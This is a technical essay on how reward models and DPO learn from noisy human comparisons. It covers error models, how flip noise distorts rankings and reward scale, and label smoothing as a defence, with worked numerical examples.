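# Data augmentation and label smoothing as defences against noisy human comparisons

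## How reward models learn from comparisons, and the kinds of error in the labels

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs, giving higher scores to those that people prefer. Developers train it on comparisons, in which an annotator looks at two outputs, such as two answers to a question or two clips of a simulated robot walking, and picks the better one. Each choice becomes a label, and the reward model learns scores that fit the labels. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the AI system so that its outputs score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

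RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models. When a program can check an answer, developers can use the result of the check as the reward. They use comparisons mainly for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this stage often relies on noisier data.

Some labels are wrong because people tire, misread, click the wrong button or occasionally lie. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the noisy share of the comparisons behind language models at 20 to 40%. A reward model learns from wrong labels as readily as from right ones. Two defences are label smoothing (softer training targets) and data augmentation (extra examples made by altering or blending real ones). Others correct the training loss for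 a known error rate or limit the influence of any single comparison. How well any of these defences works depends on the kind of error, and researchers use "noise" for several different kinds.

### From comparisons to scores

Nearly all of this work starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers output a to output b depends only on the difference between the two scores:

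P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Since only differences matter, adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

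To train the network, developers compute a margin for each comparison, written Δ: the score of the output that the label favours, minus the score of the other one. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ)

This is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If the reward model ranks the pair in the opposite order to the label, with a margin of −5, the loss is 5.007.

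The slope of this curve matters even more than its height because the slope determines how strongly one comparison changes the scores. Its size is σ(−Δ), which is 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.993 at −5, about 150 times as much. When labels are correct, this helps because training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model still gets wrong. But if the reward model already orders a pair correctly by a wide margin, a mistaken label on that pair has close to the largest effect that any comparison can have.

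### Control tasks and language models

Experiments on noisy comparisons come from two settings. The first is control tasks, in which an agent learns to move a simulated robot or play a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and trained a network to score each moment in a clip. A clip's score is the sum of its moments' scores. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and between half an hour and five hours of their time was enough for the agent to learn most of the tasks.

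Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed PEBBLE, the usual baseline today, to need fewer comparisons. The agent first explores with no reward, seeking out varied situations so that the early clips give the teacher something to judge. Then the teacher compares clips, the reward model learns from the labels, and the agent trains on the learned reward. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all of the agent's past experience with the new version. Label errors can compound as this cycle repeats, because a wrong reward changes what the agent does and therefore which clips the teacher compares next.

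In the other setting, annotators compare text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people choose between them. The reward model often starts as a copy of that language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference model.

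Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does away with the separate reward model. The best language model for the goal just described obeys a known formula, and solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the language model being trained gives to answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO can therefore treat β times the log-ratio as an implicit reward, compute a margin from it and minimise the same ℓ(Δ). If β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the margin is 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69, which corresponds to a two-in-three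 probability for the observed label. Most of what holds for a reward model's loss also holds for DPO.

A control task has a true reward written into the simulator, so experimenters can check exactly how noise affected the agent. Text tasks have no such reward, so experimenters usually use a large reward model instead.

### Four things that go by the name of noise

Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a sincere annotator with stable tastes sometimes picks the lower-scoring output. This happens 27% of the time when the true gap is 1, and under 1% of the time when it is 5. These upsets are informative because their frequency reveals the size of the gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the model differed from their noiseless versions. (If every pair had the same gap, that rate would imply a gap of about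 0.7.) The scaling trend under study still held, but with a slightly looser fit, which the paper tentatively attributes to needing more comparisons before the noise averages out.

Annotators can also be less sensitive to quality than the plain model assumes. If Δ now denotes the true gap between the outputs, the chance of a correct label is σ(kΔ), with k below 1. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which halving every gap lowers the chance that annotators label a pair correctly from 90% to 75%. Errors still become less likely as the gap grows.

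**Uniform flips.** Other errors do not fade. A slip of the mouse is as likely on an obvious comparison as on a close one. If each label has the same probability ε of coming out reversed, the chance of a correct label is

(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)

Christiano and colleagues built this into their reward model in 2017, on the grounds that human raters make errors at a constant rate that does not fall to zero even for extreme differences. They assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. Since half of all random answers are right by luck, that amounts to ε = 0.05. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, set the two formulas side by side, and a few numbers show how far apart they are:

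| Annotator | Wrong labels at a gap of 1 | At a gap of 5 | At a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry, σ(Δ) | 26.9% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Low sensitivity, k = 0.5 | 37.8% | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Slightly low sensitivity, k = 0.78 | 31.4% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| Uniform flips, ε = 0.1 | 31.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |

At a gap of 1, the annotator with k = 0.78 and the one with a 10% flip rate make errors at almost the same rate. At a gap of 5, the one who flips labels makes about five times as many errors. Flips are therefore easiest to detect in clear-cut comparisons, and a dataset made up only of close calls gives little evidence about which formula applies. Low sensitivity only shrinks the scale of the rewards, and multiplying all the scores by 1/k restores it. But rescaling can't undo flips, because the chance of a correct label never rises above 1 − ε, however large the gap.

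**Feature-dependent flips.** The probability of a flip may also depend on what is in the pair. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) defines a noise function that gives each pair of clips its own flip probability. Uniform noise is the special case where the function is constant. In one version, the probability rises as the clips become more alike, following 1 divided by the squared distance between them, up to a maximum of 1. In another, it depends on the force in the robot's joints, since violent movement can make any clip look unstable. A third flips the labels on the pairs where the reward model is least certain.

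Similarity noise differs from Bradley–Terry randomness because two clips can look almost the same and still differ greatly in quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a football that is barely visible in the frame. Under Bradley–Terry, the better output also wins more than half the time, however small the difference in quality. But when the flip rate depends on features of the clips, it can exceed one half in some region of the data, and collecting more labels there will only reinforce the wrong order. Li and colleagues argue that these errors are hard to detect because they follow a pattern, while most cleaning methods look for random errors.

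**Careless and hostile annotators.** These errors cluster by person. Someone who clicks at random has k = 0 and is right half the time on every pair. Someone who deliberately reverses every choice has a negative k. At k = −1 and a gap of 5, 99.3% of the labels are wrong. Hosseini and colleagues point out that such a person is more useful than a random clicker if developers know who gave each label, because they can reverse that person's labels. For errors without such a pattern, including deliberate ones, *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate shift δ to each comparison, σ(Δ + δ), and assumes that δ is zero for most comparisons.

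### Disagreement that is not an error

Two careful annotators can give opposite labels without either being mistaken, because they prefer different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers, and found substantial disagreement on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In one example, the prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Differing tastes in length, format and level of detail, together with vague prompts, contributed to over 75% of the disagreements. Mistakes in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. The shares for these causes are rough, because they come from modest samples coded by hand, and the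 coders agreed only moderately. Even so, the findings are evidence against treating every minority vote as noise. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models predicted winners about as decisively on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

Even a cleverer method usually can't separate disagreement from error using the labels alone. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous either-or labels are not enough to tell them apart. When the labels on a pair split evenly, the data are identical whether every annotator is choosing at random, half firmly prefer one output and half the other, or everyone thinks it a tie but the form forced a choice.

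Asking the same annotator twice helps show whether a split reflects settled disagreement, because people with firm opinions repeat their answers, while those choosing at random contradict themselves half the time. Letting annotators abstain reveals ties. In simulations with 512 anonymous labels per comparison, a rule that used only those labels did little better than chance at deciding whether to clean the data, model individual tastes or ask again. Much preference data consists of anonymous forced choices, so a method meant to remove noise from it may instead remove a minority's tastes.

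### The scripted teachers of B-Pref

Real annotators are too slow and costly for testing one method after another, and nobody knows their true reward. Most control experiments therefore use the simulated annotators that Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, introduced. Each is a short program with access to the simulator's true reward. The starting point is an oracle that always picks the clip with the higher total, and each of the other teachers changes one thing:

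- **Mistake** reverses the oracle's answer with probability 0.1, whatever the clips.
- **Stochastic** draws its answer from the Bradley–Terry model.
- **Myopic** gives later moments more weight, multiplying by 0.9 for each step back from the end. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.
- **Equal** returns a tie, as a soft label of one half each, when the two totals are close.
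- **Skip** declines to answer when both clips are poor.

For the last two, the threshold is 10% of the current agent's average total reward over a clip of that length, so it changes as the agent's performance changes.

Mistake is pure uniform noise, and Myopic is a mild case of feature-dependent error, since it goes wrong when the important part of a clip comes early. Equal and Skip produce no wrong labels. PEBBLE and an older method both learned fairly well from these two and the oracle, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stochastic, which do produce wrong labels. On a hard four-legged walking task, Equal and Skip were even more useful than the oracle, which suggests that forcing a choice between near-identical clips itself harms learning.

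The Stochastic teacher's settings are hard to compare across tasks because its error rate depends on the scale of each task's rewards. The same setting may produce a few wrong labels on one task and many on another. When Gao and colleagues adapted the idea to text, they tuned the randomness to reach a target error rate. They dropped Myopic, Skip and Equal as unrealistic for text, kept random flips, and added an annotator whose estimate of each answer's score is off by a random amount.

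At the same error rate, the three simulated annotators did similar damage to language models trained with DPO. This is some evidence that the amount of noise affects the harm more than its type does. The type still matters when choosing a remedy, since filtering out low-confidence comparisons helped with only some types. Like B-Pref, the experiment left out the harder cases of hostile annotators and annotators whose preferences differ from one another.

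## Recovering preferences and flattening a reward model: what the difference is

A defence against label errors can succeed at three levels. At the least, the reward model should pick the right winner in each pair that annotators compared. At the next level, it also ranks all the outputs correctly, including pairs that nobody compared. At the highest, it also gets the reward gaps right, meaning how much better one output is than another. Each level guarantees the lower ones, but the reverse doesn't hold.

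Recovering preferences means learning the order of the outputs, or the gaps between their scores, that error-free labels would have given. Flattening a reward model shrinks the gaps but keeps the order, including any mistakes in it. If a model scores three outputs 0, 2 and 4, and a defence changes the scores to 0, 1 and 2, the predictions become less confident, but the third output is still ranked first even if it is really the worst.

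For many uses, a correct ranking is enough. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calls this order consistency, which means that for any two outputs, the learned gap must have the same sign as the true gap. Rescaling the scores, even nonlinearly, does no harm as long as no two outputs swap places.

Large reward gaps are harder to learn than small ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network trained on Bradley–Terry labels learns the true reward up to an added constant. Their error bound loosens as the comparisons become more lopsided, because the logistic curve flattens and the same error in win probability produces a larger error in the gap. If training understates a win probability by one percentage point, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.95, and a true gap of 5 as 4.1.

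### What uniform flips do to a majority

Let η be the probability that an error-free label favours output a over output b. Under a uniform flip rate ε, the recorded label favours a with probability

η′ = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = ε + (1 − 2ε)η

Subtracting one half from both sides gives η′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½). Flips therefore pull every probability towards one half by the same proportion. At ε = 0.2, a probability of 60% becomes 56% and 99% becomes 79.4%. The majority output stays the same for any ε below one half, so plain training can still find the right winner in each pair, given enough labels.

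Recovering preferences from noisy labels takes more data. If 60% of error-free labels favour a, it takes about 65 of them for the majority to be right 95% of the time. At a flip rate ε of 0.2, it takes about 185. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at ε = 0.2, 25 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.45.

The same formula applies to test sets. Two reward models that are right on 90% and 80% of clean comparisons will agree with 74% and 68% of the labels in a test set with ε = 0.2. The better model still scores higher, but the measured gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.

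Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this kind for language models trained with DPO and related losses. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters on a sphere, one for each preferred answer, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. Their error measure is the share of new pairs with a margin of zero or less. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability this share stays near zero as long as

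ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

Here N is the number of training examples, γ measures how tightly packed the clusters are, and O hides a constant. More data pushes the tolerable flip rate towards one half. When the clusters are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound depends on the flip rate in the same way as the majority vote does. At a flip rate of exactly one half the expected error is 50%, and just below that rate the error rises almost linearly with the flip rate.

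Im and Li checked the pattern by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on two datasets with flip rates from 0 to 50%. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the dataset whose positive and negative examples were further apart in its representations. A smaller Llama separated the same examples less well and was less robust to flips.

These results concern only which answer wins. In the theory, every example has the same two possible answers, so there is no ranking of three or more answers to get wrong, and the error measure ignores the size of the margin. The limit on training steps also matters, because a large network that trains for long enough can memorise wrong labels. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when the rate varies between examples. But even if the average is below one half, the rate can be above one half in some regions of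 the data.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured the reward people would actually gain, rather than only which answer they would prefer. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the annotators, and much smaller ones learned from its choices. Of the noisy labels, 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and the large model scored the picks. The highest gain followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.992 with clean labels to 0.951 with noisy ones for the smallest reward model, and from 0.989 to 0.963 for one about three times as large.

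This is encouraging, but R² describes the shape of the curve, not its height, so these figures don't measure how much the noise reduced reward. The noise was also mild Bradley–Terry noise, which mostly affects close comparisons, where choosing the wrong output matters little. The theory behind the noisy-label result also uses a convenient design that compares every pair within a set of answers and ranks the answers by their share of wins.

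### Right winners and a wrong ranking

Because a reward model has to fit all the comparisons with a single score per output, uniform flips can cause errors that no amount of data can fix. Suppose four outputs have true scores A = 0, B = 2, C = 4 and D = 4.5. Annotators compare only A with B, B with C, and A with D, each pair equally often and a very large number of times, and flips reverse 20% of the labels.

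Without flips, B would beat A 88.1% of the time. With them, B wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 72.85% of the time. With A's score fixed at 0, the Bradley–Terry model therefore gives B a score of log(0.7285/0.2715) = 0.99. C beats B just as often, so C's score is 1.97. D should beat A 98.9% of the time but wins only 79.3%, so D's score is 1.35. The fitted scores rank all three compared pairs correctly, but they put C 0.62 above D when it should be 0.5 below.

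The order changes because flips compress large gaps more than small ones. At ε = 0.2, no output can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so a single comparison can't produce a fitted gap above log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. C's score comes from two comparisons, through B, while D's comes from only one. Even if D's true score were 10, its fitted score would be 1.39 and C would still rank higher. In the original example, a flip rate of 1% is just enough to put C above D.

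Annotators with low sensitivity don't cause this problem. At k = 0.5, they only flatten the fitted scores, to B = 1, C = 2 and D = 2.25.

The choice of pairs makes a large difference. These are the scores that unlimited data would give at the same 20% flip rate, with equal numbers of labels for each pair:

| Pairs compared | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| A–B, B–C, A–D | 0 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.35 |
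| The same three and C–D | 0 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 1.65 |
| All six | 0 | 0.67 | 1.45 | 1.66 |

One direct comparison between C and D restores the order, as expected once all six pairs are compared. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the outputs by their average win rate against the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. Flips change an average win rate w to ε + (1 − 2ε)w, which does not change the ranking. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) reached the same result for Elo ratings in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*. They also gave an example in which uneven pairing produces a wrong ranking, even though better players do at least as well as worse ones against every opponent.

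*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) offers a way to measure how well a set of comparisons connects two outputs. If each compared pair is treated as an electrical wire with a resistance of 1, the error bound for the gap between two outputs depends partly on the effective resistance between them and partly on how well connected the whole network is. The resistance between C and D is 3 in the three-pair design, and adding a direct comparison lowers it to 0.75. The theorem covers chance errors in labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, not the bias from flips. Still, in this example the bias reverses the same pair that is weakly connected.

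Ranking by counting wins would not reliably avoid the bias. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that Bradley–Terry and similar models often fit real comparisons poorly, and found that counting wins was more robust to several kinds of noise. Counting wins correctly puts D above C here, with 79% against 73%, but only by luck, because D faced only the weakest opponent. If D's true score were 2.5, it would win 75% of the time and still rank above C, wrongly.

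Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, instead look for the ranking that agrees with as many individual judgements as possible. Their guarantee requires only that the better item in each pair is more likely to win, which remains true under uniform flips. In the three-pair design, though, D can go anywhere above A without contradicting a majority, so the method can't order C and D. Leaving them unordered is arguably right, because a Bradley–Terry fit orders them only by using the sizes of the majorities, which the flips distorted. Finding the best ranking exactly is computationally intractable for long lists, and the method ranks only the items on the list, whereas a reward model must also score new outputs.

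Real data can be far from the Bradley–Terry model for reasons other than flipped labels. Tang and colleagues tested the model on eight datasets, including about 1.5 million human-judged matches between chatbots, and rejected it on all eight. Yet Elo ratings, which rest on the same model, often predicted results better than more flexible methods when each player had few matches, because a somewhat wrong model with few parameters can predict better than a more accurate one that needs more data.

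Language-model comparisons are even sparser. Sun and colleagues point out that annotators usually compare each answer only once, so the reward model has to connect answers through shared features. The four outputs are therefore best read as four kinds of answer. If annotators rarely see two kinds side by side, the reward model must infer their order from indirect comparisons, and flips can bias that order in the same way.

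### When flattening matters

Whether flattening does harm depends on how developers use the scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so a change that preserves the order of the scores doesn't affect which answer it keeps.

Reinforcement learning does depend on the sizes of the gaps. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

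Here E[r] is the average reward of the language model's answers. The KL divergence measures how far the model π has moved from the reference model π_ref, as the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π writes. If a defence multiplies every reward by c, the objective becomes

c · E[r] − β · KL = c · (E[r] − (β/c) · KL)

The factor c in front doesn't affect which model is best, so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. For example, halving every reward doubles the effective penalty, and halving β as well cancels the change.

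The solution to this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, when β approaches zero the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference model could have written. The four outputs show what retuning β can and can't repair. Suppose the reference model finds all four equally likely:

| Scores used | β | A | B | C | D |
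|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 1 | 1% | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Fitted to all six pairs | 1 | 8% | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Fitted to all six pairs | 0.37 | 1% | 4% | 34% | 61% |
| Fitted to three pairs | 1 | 7% | 18% | 49% | 26% |
| Fitted to three pairs | 0.37 | 0.4% | 6% | 80% | 15% |

With all six pairs, the flips shrink every gap to 33–42% of its true size. This flattening is nearly uniform, so lowering β to 0.37 almost restores the probabilities that the true scores would give. With three pairs, the order is wrong, and lowering β increases the error by moving more probability to C.

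Developers may cancel the effect of flattening without meaning to. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that training systems often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Multiplying the rewards by a constant then makes no difference to the final model. Lambert describes much RLHF research as asking how best to use a "KL budget", and comparing models at equal budgets also removes the effect of scale.

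Flattening can also slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows as the reward variance shrinks, at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Reward variance is the spread of scores across the answers a language model is likely to write. A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can therefore be a worse teacher than a less accurate one whose scores are further apart. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

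Halving all the rewards cuts the variance to a quarter and raises this minimum time by a factor of about 1.6. However, developers commonly rescale rewards to a standard range before training, which removes uniform flattening but not uneven flattening. If a language model's usual answers get nearly equal scores while a few rare ones stay far apart, training will still be slow.

Shrinking scores can be useful even when it corrects no labels. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a penalty that keeps the scores in each training batch centred on zero and so restrains abnormally large ones. Their reward models did better on unfamiliar inputs, and language models trained against them matched the trusted reward more closely. Pure flattening, which multiplies every score by a constant, can't improve accuracy, but a penalty on large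 scores changes what the network learns and so can change how it ranks new outputs.

A clear preference also makes errors in the scores less harmful. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret, meaning the true reward lost by always choosing the top-scoring output. In general the bound grows with the cube root of the squared error in the learned reward, but it approaches the squared error itself if the best output is a clear favourite on nearly every prompt. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 then gives a bound of about 0.001 instead of 0.1. A defence that fails to recover the gaps may therefore do little harm on clear choices and considerable harm on close ones.

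### Tests that tell them apart

Accuracy on the compared pairs can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one, as the three-pair example shows, and the size of the margins doesn't indicate whether the order is right. Label smoothing shrinks margins by design, while a correction for a known flip rate tries to restore them, so comparing raw margins or results at a single β can mislead in either direction. Five tests are more informative.

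- **Rank agreement with a trusted reward.** Take many outputs, including pairs that annotators never compared, and count how often the reward model and the trusted reward order two of them differently. This share is a form of Kendall's tau, the measure that Zhang and Chen use. Flattening leaves it unchanged. In the three-pair example it is one in six, and recovery would bring it down to zero.

- **Likelihood after rescaling.** On clean comparisons that the model hasn't trained on, find the constant c that makes the average of −log σ(cΔ) as small as possible. Do this separately for the models with and without the defence. If the defended model is better only before rescaling, the defence changed the scale and nothing else. An advantage that remains must come from better relative gaps or a better order.

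- **Best-of-N under a trusted judge.** Let each reward model choose among the same N outputs, and have the judge score the choices. Scale plays no part in the result. A large N mainly tests the top of the ranking, where mistakes matter most for this use.

- **A baseline with its own best β.** Train language models against the undefended reward model at several values of β, and compare the best of them with the best that the defence achieves. If the defence wins only when both sides use the same β, retuning the penalty would have done the same job. DPO has β inside its loss, so each value needs a separate training run.

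- **The side taken on flipped pairs.** In experiments that add errors on purpose, researchers know which training labels they reversed. A negative margin on such a pair means that the reward model has kept the true order in spite of the label. A positive margin, however small, means that it has learned the error. Flattening brings the margin closer to zero but never changes its sign. Researchers need to check the untouched pairs as well, because a model that has learned very little will also disagree with many of the flipped labels.

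## Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a reward model on targets that are slightly less than certain. Ordinary training gives the recorded winner of each comparison a target probability of 1. A smoothing weight of α = 0.1 lowers that target to 0.9 and gives the other output 0.1. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2016) introduced the technique for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. Label smoothing requires only a small change to the loss and no knowledge of which labels are wrong.

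### The smoothed loss

With soft targets, the cross-entropy loss becomes a weighted sum of the losses for the two possible labels:

ℓ_α(Δ) = −(1 − α) log σ(Δ) − α log σ(−Δ)

The logistic function satisfies σ(−Δ) = e^(−Δ) σ(Δ), so log σ(−Δ) equals log σ(Δ) − Δ. Substituting this gives

ℓ_α(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + αΔ = ℓ(Δ) + αΔ

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and describes the extra term as a regulariser, a penalty that discourages extreme solutions. The term αΔ pulls down every recorded margin with the same force, whether the label is right or wrong.

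Smoothing also puts a ceiling on the margin. The ordinary loss pulls a margin upwards with a force of σ(−Δ), which never quite reaches zero. With smoothing, the upward pull is σ(−Δ) − α, which is zero at

Δ = log((1 − α)/α)

The ceiling is 2.94 for α = 0.05 and 2.20 for α = 0.1. Above it, training pushes the margin back down.

Smoothing does little to weaken a label that the reward model strongly contradicts. At a margin of −5, α = 0.1 lowers the label's pull by about a tenth, from 0.993 to 0.893. At a margin of 2, where the model already agrees with the label, it lowers the pull by more than four fifths, from 0.119 to 0.019. Smoothing therefore leaves a glaring mistake with nearly all its pull but removes much of the pull of most correct labels that could offset it.

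### Why smoothing does not undo flips

If the recorded labels favour output a with probability η′, the average smoothed target is

α + (1 − 2α)η′

This is the formula for uniform flips with α in place of ε. On average, smoothing has the same effect as reversing a share α of the labels at random, but it adds no randomness. When the labels already contain flips, the effective flip rate is ε + α − 2εα, or 26% at ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1. With these values, if 99% of error-free labels would favour an output, 79.4% of the recorded labels favour it, and smoothing lowers its target to 73.5%. Undoing the flips would require a negative α, which moves the target away from one half.

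Smoothing can even create an error where the labels have none. The four outputs A, B, C and D from the earlier example show how. Annotators again compare only A with B, B with C, and A with D, and unlimited labels give these scores:

| Flip rate ε | Smoothing α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.68 | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.42 | 2.83 | 2.10 |
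| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 1.02 |

With clean labels and no smoothing, D correctly ranks highest. Smoothing puts C above D, even at α = 0.05, because, like flips, it caps the gap that a single comparison can produce, here at 2.94 or 2.20. With noisy labels, C already ranks above D without smoothing, and smoothing shrinks all the scores without correcting the order.

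If annotators compare all six pairs equally often, smoothing, like uniform flips, only flattens the scores.

### What it can do with limited data

These calculations assume unlimited labels, but most language-model datasets have only one label per pair. A large network can memorise each label and keep increasing its margin, even on pairs whose labels are wrong. With smoothing, raising the margin past the ceiling no longer reduces the loss, but the network can still memorise wrong labels. If it fits a flipped label completely, the margin settles at 2.20 in favour of the wrong output.

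The more dependable benefit is calibration, which means that outputs given an 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. Suppose a reward model orders 75% of new pairs correctly, with margins of 5 on those pairs and −5 on the rest. Its average loss is 1.26, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every output a 50% chance. If every margin shrinks to 2.20 in size, the loss falls to 0.65. Accuracy stays at 75% because the order within each pair is unchanged. Dividing all the margins by 2.3 after training would have the same effect.

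Smoothing can also make calibration worse. With α = 0.1, a model that fits its targets exactly never predicts more than a 90% chance that an output is preferred, even when 99% of people prefer it. Whether this lower confidence helps depends on how overconfident the model would be without smoothing.

A network shares its parameters across pairs, so limiting the margins on some pairs also changes what it learns about others. This can improve its ranking, and some evidence from image classification supports this. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) acknowledged in *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* that smoothing looks equivalent to adding noise, but found it competitive with methods that correct the loss for label errors. They attributed this partly to its effect as a regulariser. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *To Smooth or Not?* that the advantage vanishes at high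 noise rates, where negative smoothing does better.

### Conservative DPO

Mitchell (2023) applied smoothing to language models in *A Note on DPO with Noisy Preferences and Relationship to IPO*. The method, conservative DPO, uses the smoothed loss above and computes the margin from DPO's implicit reward. Mitchell reasons that if a share ε of the labels is flipped, the model should assign each label a probability of only 1 − ε, so α should equal ε.

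A target of 1 − ε makes sense for a single label. Suppose everyone prefers the same one of two answers and ε is 0.1. A recorded label then has a 90% chance of being right, so 90% is the right target. But if the model sees many similar pairs, the wrong labels already bring the recorded share down to 90%. Smoothing adjusts for the same errors a second time and lowers the target to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The argument for conservative DPO therefore weakens as a model goes from memorising individual labels to averaging over many of them.

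The ceiling restrains the language model less when β is smaller. At α = 0.1, training stops raising the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one once they have grown by a factor of 9^(1/β). That factor is 81 when β is 0.5, and about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. Training can reach even the larger factor, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). In an answer of 200 tokens, raising each token's probability by 12% is enough.

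### Smoothing that varies by pair

A fixed α treats an obvious choice and a close call alike. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, ask how large α should be for each pair. A single label gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which training should move. With no smoothing the estimate is right on average but varies a great deal. At α = 0.5 it doesn't vary at all, but it also ignores the label. If q is the true probability that one output wins, the squared error is smallest at

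α = 2q(1 − q)

This gives 0.02 at q = 99%, 0.18 at 90% and 0.48 at 60%. Another measure, which counts only how often the estimate is not exactly right, gives the smaller of q and 1 − q. By either measure, close calls need much more smoothing than obvious choices.

Since q is unknown, Huang and colleagues estimate it during training. They group pairs by the model's confidence and count how often the recorded labels in each group contradict the model's prediction. If 30% of the labels in a group contradict it, pairs in that group get α = 0.3. They start the count from a preset value and update it after every batch. This adds almost no computation, because training already produces the model's predictions.

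With enough data, the method's predictions end up closer to one half than the true probabilities. A true probability p above one half becomes 1 − 2p + 2p², so 99% becomes 98%, 90% becomes 82% and 60% becomes 52%. The favourite in each pair stays the same, but the gap in log-odds between the two options shrinks, and smaller gaps shrink by a larger proportion. The 99% pair keeps about 85% of its gap, while the 60% pair keeps only about 20%.

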